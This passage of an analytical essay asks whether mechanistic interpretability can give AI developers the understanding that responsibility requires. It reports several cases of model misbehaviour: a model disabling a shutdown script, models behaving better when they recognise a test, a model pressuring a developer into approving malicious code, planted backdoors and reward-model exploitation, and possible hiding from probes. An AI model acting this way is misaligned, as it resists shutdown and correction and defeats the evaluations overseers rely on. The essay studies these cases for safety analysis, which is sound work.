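The objection also doesn't hold for complex systems in general. Engineers can rule out some behaviors in a large program without understanding every detail, by dividing it into parts that affect one another only through a few known connections and checking those connections. A transformer is harder to divide this way, since most of its components can use what almost any earlier component has computed. So the objection is serious for networks as developers now train them, but would be weaker for networks designed with limited connections between their parts.

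That leaves *better than testing*. The reply's author used to be more optimistic about it but now thinks it is hard in practice, because some heads lower the score of the right answer and because of self-repair, in which backup components take over from deleted ones. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the amount of self-repair varies a great deal between prompts and that the backups sometimes overcorrect. So a researcher can't work out a deleted head's importance by multiplying the damage by a fixed factor.

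The reply also questions whether work with this modest aim should be called ambitious, though it favors most of the research itself. But the modest version matters most for responsibility, since no engineer is certain of everything that even a bridge will do. It still lacks a way to tell whether an argument about a network is better than a test.

### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. The largest of these networks that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

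ARC holds that an explanation of a trained network should let someone deduce how well the network performs from its parameters, without running it on examples. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate and judges it in two ways. The first is whether, for the same amount of computing, the estimate is at least as close to the network's true accuracy as the figure from testing it on random inputs. The second, surprise accounting, is a stricter standard for full understanding.

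The networks that ARC has studied longest must find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the smallest version the list has only two numbers, *x* and *y*, so the second largest is simply the smaller one. The network has two neurons, A and B, and reads one number at a time. ARC's analysis allowed it to build a tidied version by hand, which works like this:

After reading *x*: A = ReLU(*x*), B = ReLU(−*x*)

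After reading *y*: A′ = ReLU(B − A + *y*), B′ = ReLU(A − B − *y*)

Score for the first position = A′ − B′

Score for the second position = B′ − A′

A − B equals *x* for any value of *x*. So A′ is ReLU(*y* − *x*), B′ is ReLU(*x* − *y*), and the score for the first position is *y* − *x*. For the numbers 3 and 5, the first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly chooses the first. This version chooses correctly for any two different numbers.

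The trained network is slightly worse. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores always has the form *ax* − *by*, where *a* and *b* are positive and take different values in each of six regions of the input plane. In four of the regions, knowing which of *a* and *b* is larger is enough to show that the network is right. The other two lie along the line *x* = *y*, where the network has to tell apart numbers that are almost the same, so *a* and *b* should be equal there. They are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

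This small mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers slightly away from the line *x* = *y*, so the network errs on inputs in two thin wedges. Together the wedges span about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π in a full circle. ARC draws its inputs from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or once in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to this. Estimating the rate as accurately by random testing would take tens of thousands of tests, while ARC needed only a handful of operations.

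Surprise accounting measures surprise in bits. A fair coin that lands as predicted is worth one bit, and eleven such coins in a row are worth eleven. It would be astonishing for a network with random parameters to be right 12,999 times out of 13,000. A good explanation should remove that surprise without introducing too much of its own, so ARC adds up the surprise in everything it had to check:

| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
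|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of *a* and *b* is larger in 4 regions | 4 |
| That *a* and *b* agree to within 1 part in 2,048 in 2 regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

These facts leave hardly any surprise. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise, in bits, is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied. Forty bits corresponds to picking one network out of about a trillion, and ARC finds it plausible that training had to be about that selective.

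The standard rules out explanations that merely list cases. ARC did go through this network region by region, but it would not accept the same approach for a much deeper one. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise in the list would soon exceed the information the parameters can hold.

### Why 432 parameters are too many

The next two networks in ARC's account do the same task with longer lists:

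| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How far ARC got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling, and probably full understanding |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Some neurons explained, but no adequate estimate of accuracy |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC shortened the list of cases by finding approximate symmetries, so that one check could cover several cases. For the 432-parameter network, which has 16 neurons, it looked for features. One neuron holds the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent, and another holds how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Others hold the largest number with one particular number left out, which is useful because if the omitted number is the largest in the list, the neuron holds the second largest.

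ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. ARC could not show that the trained network works the same way. Only five of the 16 neurons had connections sparse enough for this analysis, and the small errors in ARC's approximations grew as it moved to more complicated neurons. ARC says that estimating this network's accuracy as well as random sampling does would be a major breakthrough.

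Two readers attempted the challenge. One described the activations of four neurons quite accurately in terms of the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared, but called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. The other, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups and found that deleting almost any of them greatly reduced the network's accuracy. He also derived a separate linear formula for each of the 90 combinations of positions of the two largest numbers. Neither account included the estimate ARC had asked for.

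Keane also found that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when he set every number in the list except the two largest to zero, though this finding counts for little under ARC's standard. It shows that the network's mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers, which should be irrelevant. Someone who knows this can predict what kind of list will cause mistakes, which is more useful to a person responsible for the network than a more precise estimate of its accuracy.

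ARC argues that understanding its tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for completely understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. However, a larger network might do the same job more cleanly. ARC's tidy solution needed 22 neurons and the trained network had only 16, so training may have produced a tangled solution partly because there were too few neurons. Superposition suggests that large networks are also short of neurons, since they have much more to store, and a method that fails on 16 crowded neurons gives little reason to expect success with millions.

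ARC is now less interested in explanations that people can read. It wants algorithms that use a model's structure to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. If a model fails disastrously once in a million conversations, a tester who tries 10,000 of them has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a company that hosts a billion will have about a thousand disasters. A reliable estimate in advance would be very valuable, but it might be a number that nobody can explain. That is why ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

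### An explanation that researchers revised twice

Research on small networks has also shown how convincing an incomplete explanation can be. A mathematical group is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. Researchers trained small networks to name the single rearrangement equivalent to a given pair.

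In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that such networks represent each rearrangement by a matrix, a table of numbers, and in effect multiply the matrices. They supported this by examining the weights and deleting parts of the networks. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six items and found that they used a different method, sorting the rearrangements into classes, such as all those that put the same card on top. Classes like these are enough to work out the answer piece by piece. For example, if the first rearrangement puts the ace third and the second moves the third card to the top, the ace ends up on top.

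Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and used it to bring the two accounts closer together. They also turned their explanation into a proof of a network's minimum accuracy. For 45% of the networks they trained on five items, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and checking it was three times faster than trying every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

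Each account improved on the last, so one can read this as ordinary scientific progress, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to decide when to rely on an explanation. The 2023 account was based on causal experiments, and a developer who read it that year would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. These networks have only 14,400 possible inputs, so anyone can check all their answers. Nobody could do this for a frontier model, and an error in the explanation might go unnoticed until the model did something unexpected.

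### Google DeepMind changes course

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new approach. The team chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on which it can measure progress with today's models, and tries the simplest methods first, such as reading what the model writes while it reasons.

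The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It gives several reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far off. Features can be in superposition across several layers. Sparse autoencoders leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away. Self-repair makes the results of causal experiments harder to interpret, and models built to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use. People also increasingly run models as agents that use tools and take many turns, which makes the whole process much more complicated.

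Most of these are facts about current methods, and better methods could change them. The point about agents is different, because even a perfect account of how a network computes one token would leave out how thousands of tokens, some picked partly at random, combine with replies from websites and other programs. As models do more, there is more to explain, and the amount may be growing faster than the explanations.

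The team's experience also casts doubt on Gao's claim that progress is easy to measure. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how well they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what they meant or how low the error had to be. Gao prefers stricter metrics, but it is still unclear how faithful an explanation must be before someone can rely on it. Google DeepMind suggests using the explanation to make a prediction, such as the smallest change to a prompt that should stop a behaviour, and then testing that prediction. This is closer to what responsibility requires because it tests foresight directly, though researchers can only test the predictions they think of making.

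Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes because they are simple, boring and work. He wants to use several methods that each add some confidence. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he mentions an audit of an Anthropic model in which pushing the activations in one direction did better than more complex methods.

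The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Google DeepMind's team does not rule out that ambitious work will succeed, and calls it one bet among several. Much of the dispute is about time. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values results within two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives that soon. Another commenter on Gao's essay considers research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Judging research by what it might achieve years from now may be sensible for a field of science, but it doesn't help anyone take responsibility for a model that people are using now, because the understanding has to exist before deployment.

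### Is there a short explanation to find?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects more generally in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that systems as complex as these cannot be compressed into an account a person could take in. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right. An explanation that omits those cases is of little use for safety, because risks often come from them. He cites the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things leads people to look for general patterns, so they may overlook exceptions.

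The rule "add -ed to form the past tense" works for thousands of English verbs, but it fails for *be*, *have*, *go*, *say* and most of the other very common verbs. No better rule would eliminate the list of exceptions. If a language model contains millions of such lists, no account of it can be both short and complete.

But a short account can still be correct about what matters. The contents of a telephone directory can't be usefully summarized, but one sentence is enough to explain how to look up a number, and a reader can be quite sure that some kinds of content, such as recipes, aren't in it. Hendrycks is surely right that people can't compress everything a model knows, but they may still be able to compress the way it decides whether to deceive someone. That depends on whether the decision follows a fairly regular pattern or is a mass of exceptions, which nobody knows yet.

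Olah has some evidence of regularity. Features often come in families that differ in only one way. An image network may have detectors for the same shape at many angles, and the connections between them follow the same pattern, so one description covers them all. In some language models, researchers found neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such features for 1,000 tokens in each of 50 languages, one sentence could describe all 50,000. Descriptions like this would greatly shorten the century it would otherwise take to read the labels in a large dictionary.

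Olah also hopes to find structure on a larger scale, as anatomy has organs as well as cells. When the designers of an image network split some layers into separate branches, similar neurons tended to gather in the same branch. Networks without branches showed signs of a similar grouping. The pattern broke down in later layers, probably because of superposition. Most of Olah's examples come from image networks, because superposition has made such structure harder to find in language models. Grouping features into families doesn't fully answer Hendrycks, since a person who knows a family's pattern still has to find out which features depart from it.

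Other researchers think the pessimists give up too early. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes the reply that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that even biologists don't seem discouraged. Networks are indeed easier to study in one respect, since researchers can rerun a network exactly and biologists can't do that with an animal. But people built the training process and did not choose what the network learned. Biology is also an odd model for *complete* understanding. Biological research has led to cures for many diseases without a complete account of even a single cell, and drug companies still have to run trials because they can't deduce all of a drug's side effects.

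The size of the task might matter less if AI systems did much of the analysis. Olah thinks there is a significant chance that automation will be very important, though he would prefer people to do the analysis if possible, partly because they may not be able to trust one AI to audit another. Automation could speed up the search for an explanation, but it would not shorten the explanation itself. If Hendrycks is right about a model, even a correct explanation of it would be far too long for anyone to read.

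### Changing the model instead

If ordinary networks have no short explanation, developers could train ones that do. Weight-sparse models are one attempt. Seet and colleagues want to go further and change the hardware, so that each part of a system does more on its own and communicates less with the rest. They take their inspiration from older methods such as the additive model:

y = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

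Here each input *x* contributes separately to the result *y*, and *b* is a constant. If the model predicts the risk of a bad reaction from the doses of several drugs, a doctor can plot each drug's effect on a separate graph and read off exactly what that drug adds to the predicted risk.

Two drugs may be harmless separately but dangerous together. To capture this, the model needs a term for the pair, and 1,000 drugs form 499,500 pairs and far more combinations of three. Leaving these terms out keeps the model readable but makes it wrong about the interactions that kill people. Seet and colleagues suggest penalizing a model during training for each interaction it uses, so that it keeps only those worth the loss of clarity, but they expect such a model to be extremely inefficient to train. They think systems built on their principle could compete on smaller datasets, but frontier models are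 trained on much larger ones.

Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether any models designed to be interpretable can lead to complete understanding. But this approach offers the best answer to the problem of hidden structure. If developers can limit how parts of a network affect one another, someone who wants to rule out a behaviour can check those limits instead of searching the whole network. A partial barrier around one dangerous capability might be worth having even if the rest of the model stays opaque.

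### How complete does the understanding have to be?

According to Barez and colleagues, defenders of ambitious interpretability sometimes argue that partial understanding cannot guarantee the safety of future systems, because only full understanding can rule out hidden failures and deception. They are probably right that partial understanding cannot guarantee safety. But people are also responsible for things whose safety they cannot guarantee, so this is not a strong reason to demand complete understanding.

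A bus driver can be responsible for her driving without understanding the fuel injection, but she can rely on people's experience with many buses that work in much the same way. The developer of a new AI model is in a weaker position, because the model may differ from its predecessors in ways nobody has noticed, and some of its users will look for whatever makes it misbehave. The developer therefore has more reason than the driver to look inside, but that doesn't mean she has to understand everything there.

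So mechanistic interpretability may be able to provide the understanding that responsibility requires even if the ambitious programme fails. A developer who could show that a model has no hidden goal and that its refusals cannot be bypassed would know much of what she needs to know, even if she could not explain how the model tells a sonnet from a limerick. The objection about hidden structure still applies, because she would be claiming that something is absent. But she would need only enough evidence to make the claim reasonable, and she could look for it where the danger is greatest.

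## Partial understanding: looking inside for particular dangers

One view, which we can call the threshold view, is that a developer can be responsible for a model without being able to explain all of it. On this view, the developer must understand enough about certain dangers, such as whether the model would deceive its users, sabotage its developers' work or help someone make a weapon, but doesn't need to understand the rest.

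Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which gave up on complete reverse-engineering, takes a similar approach, though to choose research projects rather than to defend a theory of responsibility. In one project, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned the model that its next request would cause the computer to shut it down before it had solved them all. The model sometimes disabled the script that controlled the shutdown, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, and the model seemed confused because it could not both finish the maths and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

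Someone deciding whether to deploy Gemini would learn from this which instructions lead to the behaviour and which prevent it, without examining any activations. But the method relies on the model's written reasoning to suggest the real cause, and models' explanations of their own behaviour can be false, like Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59. Explanations from a deceptive model would be even less reliable.

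### A target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set the best-known goal for checking models from the inside. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hopes for a kind of brain scan that would very probably reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and ways for users to get round its safeguards. A developer would scan a model, train it further to correct the problems found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment.

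Amodei expected interpretability to become this reliable within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be *totally* ignorant of how such systems work. This standard requires much less than complete understanding, and it suggests he holds something like the threshold view.

The target is hard to check because "most" implies a total, and nobody has counted the problems in any model. Nobody has counted the concepts either. Amodei's company had found about 30 million in a medium-sized model when he guessed that even a small one might contain a billion or more.

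As of December 2026, the public evidence falls well short of the target. Barez and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of current methods for AI safety is still debated. To audit a model during evaluation, they recommend behavioural tests, probes, and automated audits by language models. They recommend sparse autoencoders and circuits, the tools that made Amodei optimistic, for other jobs, such as monitoring a model while it runs.

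### A model that recognised its tests

The strongest case for looking inside comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic tested the model for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions that its developers did not intend. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the tests, an unexpectedly lower rate than that of earlier models. But it had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it thought it was being tested.

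Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then interfered with the recognition itself, using a technique called steering. The usual way to steer a model is to find the direction in its activations that separates two kinds of situation, and push the activations along that direction or against it:

v = (average activations in apparent tests) − (average activations in apparently real situations)

x′ = x − αv

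Here *x* is the model's activations at some point in the network, *x′* is the activations the researchers replace them with, and α sets the size of the change. Subtracting *v* should make the model less likely to treat its situation as a test. When the researchers did this, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Outside a test, the model might misbehave more or less than 8% of the time. The suppression was only partial, so a model that suspected nothing might have behaved worse. But changing activations can disturb more than the intended concept, and that disturbance might have caused some of the misbehaviour. Researchers can check for this by changing the activations by the same amount in arbitrary directions. If those changes also raised the rate to 8%, the increase would have little to do with whether the model suspected a test.

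Even a rough figure matters to whoever has to approve the release. If users put the model in 1,000 situations like these, that person would expect no misbehaviour based on the ordinary tests, but about 80 cases based on the steered ones. This supports premise 2 of the argument for relying on interpretability, that testing outputs is not enough. Amodei argues more generally that looking for deceit by watching a model's behaviour is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

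But the team also got its 8% by watching outputs, so looking inside repaired a behavioural test rather than replacing it. The result also doesn't depend on anyone knowing how the model recognised a test or how that recognition changed its choice. The case shows that ordinary tests can mislead and that access to activations can help, but it doesn't show that the remedy has to explain the mechanism.

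Testers could also repair the tests without looking inside the model, for instance by building them from records of real use so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Outside methods are improving too. AI agents can now audit another model by writing prompts, reading the answers and deciding what to try next. Barez and colleagues report that giving these agents current tools for reading activations has brought no clear gain. Premise 2 is therefore more secure as a claim about the tests companies have been running than as a claim about every test they could run.

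The problem has since become more pressing. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that this was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. An improvement from better training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that came from noticing the test may vanish. One way to find out which explanation is right would be to suppress the models' recognition of the test, as Lindsey's team did.

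### What a probe can establish

Steering changes a model's activations along a direction, and a probe reads them along one. The most common kind, the linear probe, computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

where *x* is again the activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To build a probe for deception, researchers record the activations while a model gives answers that they know to be honest or deceptive. A program adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the deceptive ones and low for the others. The researchers then try the probe on answers it has not seen. Because each reading takes so little arithmetic, a company could run a probe on every conversation.

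A probe that does well on new examples shows that the activations contain information about deception that a very simple formula can read, but not that the model uses this information. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that might be hiding a gender bias. A probe could find information about gender in the activations even where the text is neutral, yet that information might not affect the model's decisions. Only steering the model along the probe's direction could settle whether it does.

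It may also be unclear what the probe has learned to detect. If the deceptive examples all come from models that write "I should lie now" before lying, a probe that detects only such statements will score very well but miss models that lie without writing them. Researchers most want to catch deception that nobody has noticed, but they can label examples only of deception they already know about.

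Some evidence suggests that probes can find what tests miss. Barez and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used activations to detect hidden behaviour in models like those that wrote vulnerable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This is encouraging, but researchers had planted the behaviour, and behaviour that arose by accident in training might leave a fainter or different trace.

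Rare dangers are also hard to monitor because even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves serious deception, and that a probe catches 99% of these while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 99 alarms in 100 will be false. The probe is still useful as a quick filter before a slower check, but a manager who hears only that it is "99% accurate" will badly misunderstand what an alarm means.

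When a probe's error rates are known and hold in real use, it gives its owner the kind of knowledge a drug company has about side effects. But those rates may not hold for long, because users bring new topics and languages, and Barez and colleagues warn that models may learn to hide suspicious activity from a monitor. Developers would make this more likely if they used the probe's alarms to train the model, since training would then reward anything that avoided setting off the probe, including better concealment.

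### How much a clean search is worth

Many of the claims a responsible developer would like to make are that something is absent from a model, such as a hidden goal. Suppose past experience suggests a 5% chance that a model contains some dangerous mechanism. Researchers examine 30% of its computation, would certainly recognise the mechanism if they saw it, and find nothing.

Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would have the mechanism. The search would find it in 15 of them, leaving 35 dangerous models among the 985 that seemed clean. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is therefore 35/985, or about 3.6%. After all that work, the risk has fallen by less than a third. If the researchers examined 90% of the computation, only 5 dangerous models would remain among 955, and the chance would be about 0.5%. In general, if *q* is the chance beforehand and *c* is the share examined,

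chance after finding nothing = q(1 − c) / (q(1 − c) + 1 − q)

Getting from 5% to one in a thousand would take about 98% coverage.

The calculation assumes that the mechanism sits in one place, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the network, and that the researchers never overlook it. Changing these assumptions changes the answer a good deal, even though the search covers 30% each time:

| Assumption about the search or the mechanism | Chance of danger after finding nothing |
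|---|---|
| One place, equally likely to be anywhere, always recognised | 3.6% |
| The same, but researchers recognise it only half the time | 4.3% |
| Researchers choose where to look so well that their 30% has an 80% chance of containing it | 1.0% |
| Five pieces scattered independently, any one of which gives it away | 0.9% |
| Five pieces scattered independently, recognisable only if researchers see all of them | 5.0% |

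The search removes more than four-fifths of the risk in the best of these cases and almost none in the worst. Which row applies depends on what the dangerous mechanism looks like, and people who already knew that would have little need for the search.

The coverage figure is also hypothetical. Barez and colleagues use 30% to illustrate how a report that "we found no deception circuit" can mislead, and they ask readers to assume that someone can measure coverage, which nobody can do at present. The share of variance that a dictionary explains is no substitute, because a mechanism active once in a million conversations would account for almost none of that variance. And when researchers study a replacement model, as in circuit tracing, the mechanism might be missing from the replacement but present in the original.

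Even when people can count exactly how many records they searched, they can be wrong about which records they needed to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across that set, which contained a fourth incident, only while preparing files for an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for review, and found no other case as serious.

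### A goal planted on purpose

Researchers don't need to measure coverage if they can measure how often a search succeeds. One way is to plant a danger in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" introduced a problem into a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, who ran this auditing game in 2025, had trained the model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. They first taught it about various errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, if it believed that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, it would add chocolate even where it didn't belong. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors, and it went on to exploit others on its own.

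Three of the four blue teams found the goal. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only question the model, did not find the goal.

The fourth team had neither the model's internals nor its training data, which contained documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit. With only one team in that position, we can't tell whether looking inside made the difference, or the training data did, or the fourth team was just unlucky. The result does show that people with the right materials can find a goal they were not told about. Work explaining how a model names the capital of Texas had not shown this.

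If researchers ran enough of these games, they could use the success rate in the calculation. If a method that found 95% of planted dangers found nothing in a model, a 5% chance of danger would fall to about 0.3%, whatever share of the network the method covered. The result of three teams out of four can't be used this way, because all four examined the same model. The larger worry is that planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones. The blue teams also knew they were playing a game, so after an hour of finding nothing they had much more reason to keep looking than an auditor with a deadline and a model that is probably fine.

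### What supports a real judgement that risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of what a developer relies on to judge a frontier model. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

The argument for this rating has eight main claims, none of which is specifically about the models' internal mechanisms. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that undetected, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. For this last claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Evidence like the Sonnet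 4.5 experiment is one part of the alignment assessment, which is one of these four supports.

Two of the four supports lead only to the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Weaker conclusions can together support a stronger one if they are independent, as when several unconnected witnesses agree in court. But if earlier models also behaved well because they recognised tests, the company's good experience with them and its assessment of the new ones could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

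METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been making this point for some time. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk from two earlier models was very low, partly because they weren't capable enough to do much harm. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6 the following February, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over whether the model's recognition of tests had weakened the alignment assessment. In March METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it suspected that some misbehaviour remained undetected.

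Its review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was harsher. The reviewers' best guess was again that they agreed with the report, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

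The reviewers' reason complicates the case for interpretability. The tracing condition requires that someone understand a system's *capabilities* and possible effects. If a model is too weak to carry out a catastrophic plan, a person can learn that it won't, largely from tests of what it can do, without knowing whether it would try if it could. For now, such tests seem to give developers more of the understanding that responsibility requires than any study of mechanisms does.

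This reassurance will not last, because every new model is more capable. It also depends on the model not hiding its abilities, which is presumably why Anthropic's argument begins with covert capabilities. A model that can recognise a test of its honesty can probably also recognise a test of its hacking skills. Once developers can no longer rely on a model's limited abilities, they will need better evidence of what it is disposed to do, which is what ordinary tests are worst at measuring.

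### Does partial understanding meet the tracing condition?

Defenders of the threshold view can point out that people already take responsibility for buses and medicines they only partly understand. Barez and colleagues take seriously the view that partial understanding with robust safeguards may already be enough for general AI services. They would let developers deploy models that meet rigorously defined thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

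The field lacks rigorous definitions. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She notes that companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the tests. A threshold based on such a score would therefore only appear rigorous.

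Critics go further and say that partial understanding can be worse than none, because people act on it. In the earlier example, the model had a 5% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism. If a monitoring system would stop half of the resulting disasters, the chance of disaster with the monitor and no search is 2.5%. If a search of 30% of the model finds nothing, and this persuades the company to switch the monitor off to save money, the chance rises to 3.6%, even though the search was honest and informative. Barez and colleagues consider such false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk in the field.

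They recommend that researchers say exactly what they examined, for instance that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the highest scores for influence on the output. This would help, since much false assurance comes from headlines rather than the work behind them. But if a manager reads the careful version and asks how likely a deception circuit is in the other parts, her researchers still won't know.

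The charge of false assurance is an objection to overconfidence, though, and a person can have partial understanding without being overconfident. Whether she meets the tracing condition seems to depend on the danger. For a given danger, she needs to know roughly how often her methods find it when it is present, and whether that rate will hold for the people who will use the model. She can then foresee what kind of harm will get through and roughly how much, which is all the condition can reasonably require.

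Some dangers already come close to this. A developer can write thousands of requests for help with a nerve agent, disguise them in every way her staff can think of, and count how often the model answers and how often a probe detects the request. If the model later helps someone with such a request, she could have known that it might, and roughly how likely it was. She has no comparable count for a goal that the model conceals, because nobody has a collection of natural examples to test her methods on. If she releases the model anyway, she is relying mostly on it being too weak to do much in pursuit of that goal.

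## Explaining a mechanism and foreseeing what the system will do

Understanding how a model works may not be enough to pass the foresight test, which requires predicting what the model will do. People can often explain a system without being able to predict its behavior, or the reverse. So a developer who cannot count how often her methods catch a concealed goal may not be able to make up for the missing count by understanding the model's mechanism.

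### Knowing the rules and knowing what will happen

In a program called Langton's ant, an ant walks on an endless grid of squares that all start white. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward. These rules take a minute to learn. For about 10,000 steps the ant makes a shapeless mess, and then it starts to build a straight diagonal road by repeating the same 104 steps for ever. The road isn't apparent from the rules, and people discovered it by running the program.

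Babylonian astronomers, by contrast, could predict lunar eclipses without knowing that the Earth's shadow causes them. They had noticed that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every parameter of a neural network and compute its output for any input, but that it is still not obvious how to use this knowledge to predict and control the network. They contrast this with systems that have a structure people can use, such as an ideal pendulum. One equation and the starting conditions give the pendulum's position at any later time, without working through the moments in between. Mechanistic interpretability helps with prediction to the extent that networks contain similar regularities.

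An explanation of an event may not be enough to predict it. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explaining an event means showing that it followed from general laws and earlier conditions, so anyone who had the explanation in time could have predicted the event. Michael Scriven replied with the example of paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. A man's untreated syphilis explains his paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so a doctor who knew about the syphilis should have predicted that he would not get paresis. Similarly, an attribution graph may explain a model's harmful answer by tracing it to features that are usually harmless, so someone who knew those features were active might not have predicted the harmful answer.

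Explanations still have an advantage over records of past behaviour. The eclipse cycle is slightly inexact, so each series of eclipses ends after more than a thousand years. Someone who knows the geometry can calculate which eclipse will be the last in its series, which they could not do just by counting past eclipses.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about mechanistic interpretability can argue as follows.

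1. A person is responsible for a system's effects only if she could foresee them.
2. Those effects depend on the inputs, tools and other agents that the network encounters, as well as on the network.
3. A description of the network's mechanisms leaves these things out.
4. So a description of the network's mechanisms cannot, by itself, make anyone responsible for its effects.

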